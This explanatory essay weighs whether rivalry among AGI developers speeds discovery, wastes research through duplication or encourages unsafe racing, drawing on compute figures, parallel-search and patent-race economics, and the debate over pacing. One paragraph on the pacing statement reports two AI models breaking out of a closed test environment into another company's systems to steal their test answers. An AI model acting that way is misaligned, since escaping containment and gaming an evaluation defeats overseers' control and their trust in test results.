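# Competition Between AGI Developers: Does Rivalry Speed Discovery, Duplicate Effort or Encourage Dangerous Shortcuts?

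## The rival developers and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Each has its own researchers, runs its own experiments and keeps much of what it learns secret, though their models are similar in their main design. People inside and outside these companies disagree about whether this competition is good. Some think rivals discover more, and sooner, than a single team would. Others think the companies are paying several times over to learn the same things, or taking risks with a dangerous technology because a competitor might build it first.

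### The main developers and what they spend

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable AI models. Five of the largest are American-owned: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that runs Facebook; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. All of them build large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, computer code and plans.

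Much of their money goes on compute, or computing capacity, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates how much compute each of the five American developers was using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

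| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the frontier laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. By then, the power capacity of OpenAI's fleet had grown in two years from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes.

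OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025 against revenue of $13bn, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19bn of the spending went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026), in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50bn to compute alone, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 compute budget. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the company expects revenue of about $35bn and a cash burn of $45bn in 2026.

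Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances to do so. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6bn in the second quarter to $17.5bn in the third, and it has committed to about $895bn of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes both figures from the company's filing. Not all of this spending is for research, but most of the $8.9bn that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

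Google and Meta are harder to compare with the other developers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195bn to $205bn and Meta's at $135bn to $145bn, but these are not AGI budgets, because they cover each whole company, including data centres that Google rents to others. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

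The Chinese companies that publish accounts work on a much smaller scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that MiniMax spent $141m on research compute, and Z.ai $216m, in twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. OpenAI spent about $5bn in 2024. Even so, Chinese models have not fallen far behind in measured capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines why at length.

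These companies trade with one another. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But the companies mostly do not share their research.

### How a model comes about, and where two companies can repeat each other

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different network design, a new source of training text or a new way of rewarding correct answers. Two teams can easily have the same idea, but the duplicated work wastes only some of the money spent on salaries.

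Researchers then test the ideas, usually on small models first, to learn whether a change helps and whether it still helps in larger models. They also use other models to write training material, called synthetic data. Many ideas fail at this stage. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so one company can spend money testing an idea long after a competitor found that it doesn't work.

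Next comes the large training run, which produces the named model and uses a great many chips for weeks or months. A company that understood a competitor's new method on the day of release would still have to carry out its own run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.

Staff then test what the model can do, whether it would help somebody carry out a cyberattack, and whether it behaves as they intended. Each model has to be tested separately because one model's results don't apply to another, but companies can share test designs, and two that build the same test from scratch duplicate work. After release, the company runs the finished model for customers, which is called inference. Rivals duplicate this too, as competing shops do, but it is not research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference.

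How companies divide their research spending matters to the argument about waste. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with an estimate of what the final training runs of their released models cost. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models; without that family, it is about 12%.

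Developers therefore have the most room to repeat each other's work where outsiders never see it. A company that learns what works from the leaders could also, in principle, match their results for a fraction of the cost. If followers do skip the exploration, final training runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly conclude little from three companies.

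### When repetition is waste and when it is not

Duplication here means research spending that reproduces what another team has found or is about to find, without adding new knowledge or a useful check. Much work that looks repetitive does add one of these, so it does not count as duplication.

Some duplicated work helps check earlier results. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics working from limited public information came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team repeated work that had already been done, but when outsiders can reproduce a result, people don't have to rely on one company's claims.

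Other repetition insures against failure. In parallel search, teams try several approaches to one problem at once because nobody knows which will work. If two approaches each have an even chance of success, trying both raises the chance of at least one success from one-half to three-quarters, provided they do not fail for the same reason. The losing team's work was not wasted effort when the teams had to choose, even if it looks that way afterwards. DeepSeek may provide this kind of insurance. Epoch AI suggests that a company with little compute has reason to gamble on risky methods that would save a lot of it, whereas a company about to start a very large training run may prefer a recipe it knows. If both companies tried the same recipe, the second attempt would provide little insurance.

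Some of the work rivals do only repeats what another developer has already done. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, and several other developers released reasoning models within months. OpenAI had not published its full method, so the followers had to work much of it out again. Any spending on dead ends that OpenAI had already ruled out was duplication. But some of the followers used several times less training compute, and their methods for doing so were new knowledge. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the spending was duplication.

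The followers also knew it could be done, an advantage OpenAI lacked. This knowledge was a spillover, a benefit that one developer's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers occur through published papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. They also occur when one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges. Spillovers reduce duplication because companies need not rediscover what they can learn for free, but they also give the company that paid for a discovery a reason to hide its next one.

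The kind of research being repeated or passed on also matters. Capability research makes models able to do more, as the work on o1 did. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm or escape human direction, for example by finding ways to see what is happening inside them. The two overlap, because a method that gets a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Still, people who worry about speed will prefer spillovers of safety research, which let every developer be more careful, to spillovers of capability research, which let every developer go faster.

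### Three separate questions

Arguments about the AI race tend to conflate the questions of whether rivalry produces more discovery, whether it wastes resources, and whether it raises the risk of disaster. Answering yes to one of them does not answer the other two.

If five companies compete and one of them makes a breakthrough a year sooner than a single laboratory would have, rivalry has sped up discovery. If the other four spent that year on the same experiments, rivalry has also wasted most of their money, and whether the waste was justified depends on how much it is worth to have the breakthrough a year earlier. Whether the winner skipped its safety tests is a separate question, which can't be answered from the speed of the discovery or the amount of duplicated work.

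Reducing duplicated work does not by itself make AI development safer. Five companies that shared every finding would waste little effort but could still race to release their models. The money saved by not repeating experiments would probably go toward more compute, so models would improve faster and everyone would have less time to test them. Duplicated work may even slow the race, which is a problem for anyone who objects to both the waste and the danger.

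The question about disaster sets this dispute apart from ordinary arguments over competition in industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work and institutions can keep up. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement to a recent security breach in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Experts told Nolan that the signatories wanted a government involved because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to a less cautious rival.

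One of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, thinks rivalry both weakens and improves safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practices attracts the best recruits and its competitors copy the practices to keep up. Amodei adds that this works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. The argument is more candid about the problem than most, but it also justifies Anthropic's own position near the front, so it needs support from evidence that does not come from Anthropic.

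### Four views

The answer to each of the three questions also depends on what other way of doing the research rivalry is compared with. The people in this dispute have different alternatives in mind.

Defenders of rivalry would leave it largely as it is. They expect separate teams to try more approaches than one organisation would allow, and to catch each other's mistakes. Teams could do this by challenging a competitor's results or through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents test their disagreement using a procedure they both accept.

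Critics reply that competition leads developers to duplicate one another's research and keep useful findings secret, and that it rewards those who cut corners on safety. Many of these critics have no remedy.

Supporters of a pooled project want a single organisation to take over the AGI research that several now carry out, so that researchers don't repeat each other's failed experiments or race against rivals. They have to explain who would control this organisation and who would notice its errors.

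A fourth group, which includes Amodei, would keep several developers but have them share some of their research, especially on safety, and accept common limits. Amodei asks for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast frontier AI advances, but considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

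## The case that rivalry speeds discovery

Defenders of rivalry have to explain why several companies would discover more, or discover it sooner, than one organisation with the same money and staff. Most of their explanations come from the economics of research, a field much older than the AI industry. Separate companies may try different ideas, so one failure does not end the search. A company with competitors may have more to gain from innovating. When a company backs the wrong idea, its investors and researchers can move to another company.

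### Trying several ideas at once

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied how the Air Force should pay for new weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the Air Force should often fund competing designs in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought this made most sense when the goal was a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

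Scherer (2011) retells and extends a numerical example from Nelson (1961) in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10m, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of being a good design. A good design needs another $50m and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100m and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90m and the expected time is 58 months. With two built in parallel, the cost falls to $88m and the time to 50.8 months. The second prototype pays for itself because it makes the air force much less likely to end up with a poor design. Further prototypes save time but raise the cost. If each month of delay costs $1m, three prototypes give the lowest total cost.

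Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out a cheaper option. The air force could build one prototype at a time and stop when it found a good design. If it tried up to three in turn, it would spend $80.4m on average but wait 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1m, building three at once is still better, at a total of about $137m against $146m. The main benefit of parallel search is therefore speed. Scherer's calculations also show that more attempts are worthwhile when success is worth more and when each attempt is less likely to work. People who expect great benefits from AGI and think that nobody yet knows how to build it can apply both results, but those who think AGI would be dangerous if it came early cannot count the time saved as a benefit.

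Suppose that N developers each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent probability p of working. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 20% with one developer and 67% with five. Each new developer adds less than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points and the fifth adds about 8.

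But the five may not try different things, because they read the same papers and watch each other's products. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all follow the same idea and succeed or fail together. The chance of success then becomes half of 67% plus half of 20%, or about 44%.

| Number of developers | Chance of a success if all try different ideas | Chance of a success if there is an even chance that all follow the same idea |
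|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |

Five developers who may herd in this way cost more than three who are certain to try different ideas, and they are less likely to succeed. Whether rivalry speeds discovery therefore depends heavily on how similar the real developers' research is. A later section looks at the evidence.

In practice, a few innovations are worth far more than the rest, whereas the discussion so far has treated all successes as equal. Scherer reports that in the samples studied, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits. To see what this means for parallel search, Scherer simulated throwing darts at a board with 100 hidden prizes, most of them small and a few enormous. When throws were cheap, it was worth making 100 or more, even though about 36 of every 100 hit a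 prize already won. Defenders of rivalry can thus accept a lot of duplication to avoid missing a rare large discovery. But when a throw cost $8,000, slightly more than the average prize, 20 throws did better than 40. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that some duplication is worthwhile for the same reason, but shows that competing firms can duplicate too much.

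### Why a company with rivals may have more to gain

A monopolist profits from its existing product, and a better one would replace some or all of that profit. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist therefore has less reason to innovate than an inventor in a competitive industry. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

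For example, suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product when the price is P dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. Competing firms drive the price down to $60 and make no profit. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost of each unit to $10, the monopolist lowers its price to $55, sells 45 units and earns $2,025, a gain of $1,625. An inventor who licenses the method to competing firms can collect $2,025 in royalties, and all of it is a gain because the inventor had no earlier profit to lose.

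Arrow proved that the inventor in the competitive industry also gains more than the monopolist from small improvements. If the cost falls only to $40, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most $20, because the firms would keep using the old method if the royalty were higher. The inventor earns $800 on 40 units. The monopolist's profit rises from $400 to $900, a gain of $500.

The replacement effect applies only to a company with a profitable product to replace, as Google has. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, describe how Google gives search away and earns money from advertising. An AI assistant that answers questions directly could take users away from those advertisements. OpenAI had no such business to protect. Arrow was also describing a monopolist that newcomers cannot challenge, and he counted a company with only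 a temporary lead as closer to competition. No AI developer is a secure monopolist today, so his argument is mainly a warning about what might happen if one became so. It is of little use for judging a pooled project under a government that did not seek profit.

There is also reason to doubt that the argument about cheaper production methods applies to new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that sells both the old product and the new one with two competing firms that sell one each. The monopolist has the greater incentive to innovate whenever the new product has higher quality. AI developers mostly release models that are better than their old ones.

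Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a different objection in 1982, which was that a monopolist may innovate to keep a newcomer out. Suppose a monopolist earns $10bn a year, but if a newcomer patents a new technology first, the two will compete and earn $4bn each. The newcomer would pay up to $4bn a year for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to $6bn, the amount it would lose if the newcomer got it. Griffith and Van Reenen call this a pre-emption incentive. It makes the monopolist innovate more, but only because a rival might appear, so it is still an argument for keeping the market open to newcomers.

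Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped this assumption and got the opposite result, with the established firm investing less than the challenger and winning less than half the time. Reinganum's model is closer to AI research, where nobody can buy a breakthrough for a known price. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also objected that if firms can sell patents to each other, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell the patent to the monopolist afterwards.

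### Why more competition can mean less innovation

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that competition could also discourage innovation, because companies spend money on research in the hope of large profits, and imitators quickly compete those profits away. If he was right, having as many AI developers as possible may not be best for innovation.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found signs of both effects. They studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. Because innovation can itself affect competition, they also looked at changes in competition that came from government decisions,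 such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

Their explanation depends on whether firms are level with each other. In an industry with two firms, for example, the one a step ahead might earn $100m and the other nothing. If the two are level and avoid competing on price, each earns $50m, and pulling ahead would earn a firm $50m more. If they are level and compete fiercely, neither earns anything, and pulling ahead would earn a firm the full $100m. Fierce competition therefore gives level firms a stronger reason to innovate, because innovating lets them escape it.

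Fierce competition has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind. Catching up is worth $50m if the two firms will then compete only mildly, but if they will compete fiercely, its only value is the chance of pulling ahead later.

The curve bends because competition also changes how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms are in no hurry to innovate, so they stay level for a long time, and a little more competition spurs most of the industry. If competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. The industry then spends most of its time with one firm behind, and more competition discourages that firm further.

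Later studies have not all found the same curve. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen list supporting results from several countries, including France and Switzerland. But a study of American firms found that innovation fell as competition increased, and a study of Spanish firms found that it rose. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the curve has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Evidence from competition law is mixed too. Innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of every prosecuted American cartel found more innovation while the cartels were operating, perhaps because they left firms with more money for research.

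The AI developers have similar technology, which supports the view that rivalry speeds discovery. Aghion and colleagues found that, at any level of competition, industries innovated more when their firms had similar technology. In their model, such industries can also take more competition before innovation starts to fall. However, nobody can place the AI industry on their graph, because it measures competition by profit margins. OpenAI's losses come largely from research for future models, so they do not show that price competition has become too fierce. The model also assumes that a leader has no reason to innovate further because the follower would automatically copy its last advance, an assumption that does not describe OpenAI or Anthropic.

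### Moving money and people to better ideas

Companies differ in how well they choose projects, hire people and run experiments, and outsiders can't easily tell in advance which will do best. Competition can select the better ones afterwards. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a Darwinian process in which inefficient firms shrink or go out of business and productive ones grow.

A pooled project would have one management, good or bad. Suppose the quality of a company's management is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. On average, one company will score 50 and the best of five will score 83. Having five companies benefits research only if resources move to the best one, and in AI some of them do. Investors can put their next billion into a different developer. Even chips can move between companies without a merger, through rentals such as SpaceX's.

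Researchers also carry knowledge from one developer to another. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, it hired from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and offered some recruits more than $200m, according to Entrepreneur. Arrow had already observed that employees who change firms spread information that patents and other legal protections can't fully contain.

Discovery probably benefits most from the people who leave because their employer will not back their idea. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, but Meta was putting its money into them. In late 2025 he left to start a company that works on a different kind of model. Earlier, Amodei and other OpenAI employees left after disagreements over its direction and founded Anthropic. In an industry with only one employer, all of them would have had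 to persuade their managers or give up.

The formula for parallel search also applies to getting an idea funded. If each of five funders has a one-in-five chance of backing an unusual idea, and they judge it independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will back it, compared with 20% if there is only one funder.

Secrecy is one reason selection works less well than this suggests. Arrow thought research should start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information came in, with each decision drawing on everything learned so far. Rival companies can't do this, because each knows only its own failures and whatever leaks out. Investors know even less, and mostly judge developers by the products they release.

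Selection also reduces variety. When one approach succeeds, money and people move to it from the alternatives. That is sensible if the approach is the best, but it makes the remaining developers more alike. If the chance that all five follow the same idea rises from 50% to 90%, their combined chance of success in the earlier example falls from 44% to 25%, only slightly more than one developer would have alone.

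To show that an idea works at the frontier, dissenters also need a backer who can pay for compute on roughly the scale of the companies they left.

### The opponents of a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of pacing among the heads of the large developers. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Zuckerberg said in an interview, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He argued that each company should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem.

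Zuckerberg's reasons concern safety more than the speed of discovery. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports his argument that customers will reject AI agents that do not do what they ask, which gives every developer "a strong natural incentive" to prevent this. He adds that companies face legal liability for harm, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026). He also thinks developers should use most of their compute to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

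Zuckerberg comes closer to an argument about discovery in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues for distributing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, widely rather than centralising it. As PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* summarises the argument, a single business that controlled superintelligence would out-compete everyone else and leave fewer competitors, whereas small teams with their own AI agents could do work that now takes many more people. If that includes research, the number of separate attempts at a problem could grow enormously. But this is an argument for giving many people access to AI, and it doesn't settle how many companies should develop it, since one developer could sell to everyone and several could sell only to governments.

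Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, objects that Zuckerberg spent the 2010s making social media more addictive and more politically extreme with little thought for the consequences. This objection is relevant to the claim that commercial incentives are enough, though it doesn't refute the argument. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18bn to settle American states' claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers.

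Four consumers sued four developers, but not Meta, in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the push for pacing is an agreement between competitors to hold back improvements to their products (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). On the same day, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defended the industry's change of mind as responsible and not self-interested. The complaint relies on the usual presumption of competition law that customers lose when rivals agree not to compete. That presumption is reasonable for most products, but supporters of pacing think AGI could harm many people who never bought it.

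### Could one organisation do the same?

The formula for parallel search applies equally to a single organisation and to a group of rivals. If one organisation funds five different approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, it has the same 67% chance of success as five companies that each try one. It could also let the teams share their results. In Nelson's own example, a single buyer, an air force, pays for all the prototypes. The argument therefore supports variety in research, and supports rivalry only if rivals produce more variety than a single organisation would.

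Single organisations have often tried many approaches. According to Scherer, Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of the electric lamp, and the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in 1934 while developing nylon and took five further. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, simultaneously pursued several ways of making the explosive material. In AI, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in 2025 that the company would take a "parallel approach to model development", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*.

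Defenders of rivalry reply that organisations tend to stop funding the alternatives, especially when these become expensive. Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, described this happening in military aviation in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies hoping to sell the US Army Air Corps a new aircraft built prototypes with their own money. The Air Corps flew them all and bought the best. Later, when a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5bn and $2bn to develop, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and competition ended once it had chosen. Hitch thought the results were seriously inefficient.

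Scherer warns that an organisation running several trials may favour certain broad approaches, so that the trials succeed or fail together. The same managers choose the projects, promote the people who run them and decide what counts as a promising result. One decision can end a dissenting team's funding inside such an organisation, but no single manager can close the projects at all five of today's American developers.

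But the Air Force did not always choose so early. Hitch mentions that it developed both the Atlas and the Titan missiles, and Scherer notes that in the 1990s the American military paid for two full-scale prototypes in each of the F-22 and F-35 fighter competitions. A buyer that understands the value of a second design can keep funding one, even at great expense.

In AI, a pooled project would probably face the least pressure to drop alternatives where experiments are small, because it could run thousands of them, as each developer already does. It would find it harder to justify several separate research programmes that each ended in a large training run, and today's rivalry may add something there that one organisation would not. The table gives an idea of how much. Five rivals with an even chance of herding succeed 44% of the time. A single organisation that began with five approaches and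 cut them to two would succeed 36% of the time. If it protected three different approaches, it would succeed 49% of the time, with fewer teams to pay for than the five rivals.

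## The case that rivalry wastes research

Each company decides for itself whether to try to build AGI, based on the profit it expects. Some of that profit may be money that another developer would otherwise have made. Critics of rivalry argue that this draws too much research into the same race. The waste can occur even when every company has judged its own chances correctly.

### Why an extra developer may enter when it should not

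Suppose the first company to make a certain discovery will earn $100m. An attempt costs $30m and has a 60% chance of working. A single developer would expect to earn $60m, which leaves a profit of $30m.

A second developer considers entering with a different approach, which also has a 60% chance of working. There is a 24% chance that it succeeds and the first developer fails. There is a 36% chance that both succeed, and then each is equally likely to be first. The entrant's chance of winning is therefore 24% plus half of 36%, or 42%. It expects to earn $42m by spending $30m, so it enters.

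If the discovery is also worth $100m to society, the entrant's investment is a net loss to society. It raises the chance that somebody makes the discovery from 60% to 84%, which adds $24m of expected value at a cost of $30m. The other $18m that the entrant expects to earn would otherwise have gone to the first developer. Economists use the term "business stealing" for gains that come from rivals' losses rather than from new value, though the practice is legal.

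A third developer would enter too, because it would expect to earn $31.2m. The three would spend $90m between them for a 93.6% chance of a $100m discovery. Their combined expected profit would be $3.6m, compared with $30m for one developer alone.

But most discoveries also benefit people who don't pay the inventor for them. If this one is worth $200m to society, the second developer adds $48m of value, so its entry is worthwhile. If it is worth $1bn, society would gain from a fourth developer, but the fourth stays out because the winner still earns only $100m.

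| Developer | What it expects to earn on entering | Value it adds if the discovery is worth $100m | If worth $200m | If worth $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60m | $60m | $120m | $600m |
| Second | $42m | $24m | $48m | $240m |
| Third | $31.2m | $9.6m | $19.2m | $96m |
| Fourth | $24.4m | $3.8m | $7.7m | $38.4m |

Each attempt costs $30m, so three developers enter regardless of what the discovery is worth to society. That is two too many in the first case, one too many in the second and at least one too few in the third. So the dispute about waste is largely about how much of a discovery's value the winner keeps.

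### Racing to be first

In the entry example, research either works or doesn't. Developers also care how soon it works, and can usually go faster by spending more. Around 1980 several economists built models, known as patent races, of how much developers choose to spend on speed.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each decide at the start how much to spend on research. A firm that spends more has a better chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. If the prize is V, the firm's monthly chance of success is h, its rivals' combined monthly chance is a, and money loses a fraction r of its value for each month of waiting, then the firm's expected winnings are worth Vh/(a + h + r) today. Its expected profit is that amount minus its initial spending, x.

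Loury found that as more firms join the race, each spends less, but the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Each firm still spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its own progress reduces the value of everyone else's research. Too many firms also enter if very small research programmes are inefficient. This waste arises even when the discovery is worth as much to society as to the winner.

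Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and found that each firm spends more as rivals join. In their model, firms pay a fixed cost to enter and then keep paying for research until one of them wins. Excluding the entry cost, a firm's expected profit is now (Vh − x)/(a + h + r), where x is its monthly research spending.

In Loury's model, a new rival makes a firm less likely to win without reducing its costs, so the firm has less reason to spend heavily. In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival also lowers the firm's expected costs, because the race will probably end sooner and firms stop paying when it does. Going slowly also becomes riskier, since a slow firm that would often have won eventually against a few rivals will usually lose to many.

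The following example shows both effects. The prize is $100m, and money loses 1% of its value each month. A developer can work slowly, with a 2% chance of success each month, or quickly, with a 4% chance. Each of its rivals has a 4% chance each month. If the developer pays the full cost at the start, the slow programme costs $5m and the fast one $17m. If it pays monthly, the slow programme costs $0.5m a month and the fast one $2.2m.

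| When the developer pays | Number of rivals | Expected profit if slow | Expected profit if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | $23.6m | $27.4m |
| At the start | 3 | $8.3m | $6.5m |
| Each month | 1 | $21.4m | $20.0m |
| Each month | 3 | $10.0m | $10.6m |

Adding two rivals makes the developer that pays upfront switch from fast to slow, and the one that pays monthly switch from slow to fast.

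AI developers pay in both ways. A company that signs a long contract for compute has to pay even if a rival wins, although it may be able to rent the chips to someone else. It can cut spending on salaries and short rentals much more quickly. The two models therefore don't clearly predict whether another entrant would make OpenAI or Google spend more. Both models do predict that the first discovery comes sooner with more firms, that each firm spends too much, and that too many firms can enter.

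In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also concluded that competition can push research beyond the best level for society. They warned that research may be too fast and involve too little risk-taking. For example, a developer that expects to finish a week behind its rival might pay tens of millions of dollars to finish eight days sooner than planned and take the whole prize, but society would get the discovery only one day earlier.

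A variation on the entry example shows how a race might also discourage unusual ideas. Suppose the second developer can either copy the first one's approach, so that they succeed or fail together, or try an unusual approach with a 40% chance of working. Copying gives it a 30% chance of winning and expected earnings of $30m, compared with $28m for the unusual approach. A developer determined to compete would therefore copy, which adds nothing to the chance of a discovery, although the unusual approach would have raised it by 16 percentage points. In this case, the prize discourages the variety of approaches that defenders of rivalry count on separate companies to provide.

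In all of these models the winner takes everything, which is too extreme an assumption for AI. Several developers were selling reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two AI companies that keep earning money as they advance. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller proportion, with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance equally. Only part of the gain from pulling ahead comes from taking the rival's business. However, the companies in this model pay nothing directly for research, so it cannot show how much money a race would waste.

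*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the older logic more directly, to three developers competing for commercial leadership. In Gan's model, most of the incentive to race comes from the contest for the prize. Each developer also races harder when there are more developers, as long as the total risk from a given research effort does not grow with their number. This resembles Lee and Wilde's result. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half their compute to capability research, and left out income from customers. The model illustrates how a prize could cause a race, but it is not evidence that one did.

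### The duplication exponent

Patent-race models describe a single prize. Economists who study growth want to know what happens when a whole economy does more research, and they often summarise duplication in one number. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use an equation that can be written, in a slightly simplified form, as

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the amount of research, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if researchers mostly build on earlier discoveries, and negative if they have already made the easy discoveries and harder ones remain.

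The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling research produces only 41% more ideas, and an economy needs four times the research to get twice the ideas. Jones and Williams call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. It covers accidental duplication, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement to a printer, and deliberate races for a patent.

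When λ is below one, companies overestimate how much their extra research adds. Each company is small compared with the economy, so it expects an extra dollar of research to produce as many ideas as the average dollar does. But the extra dollar also makes other people's research a little less productive, so it adds only λ times as many ideas as the average dollar, or half as many when λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams calculate that if companies took account of this effect and nothing else changed, they would cut their research by a fraction 1 − λ, which is also half when λ is 0.5.

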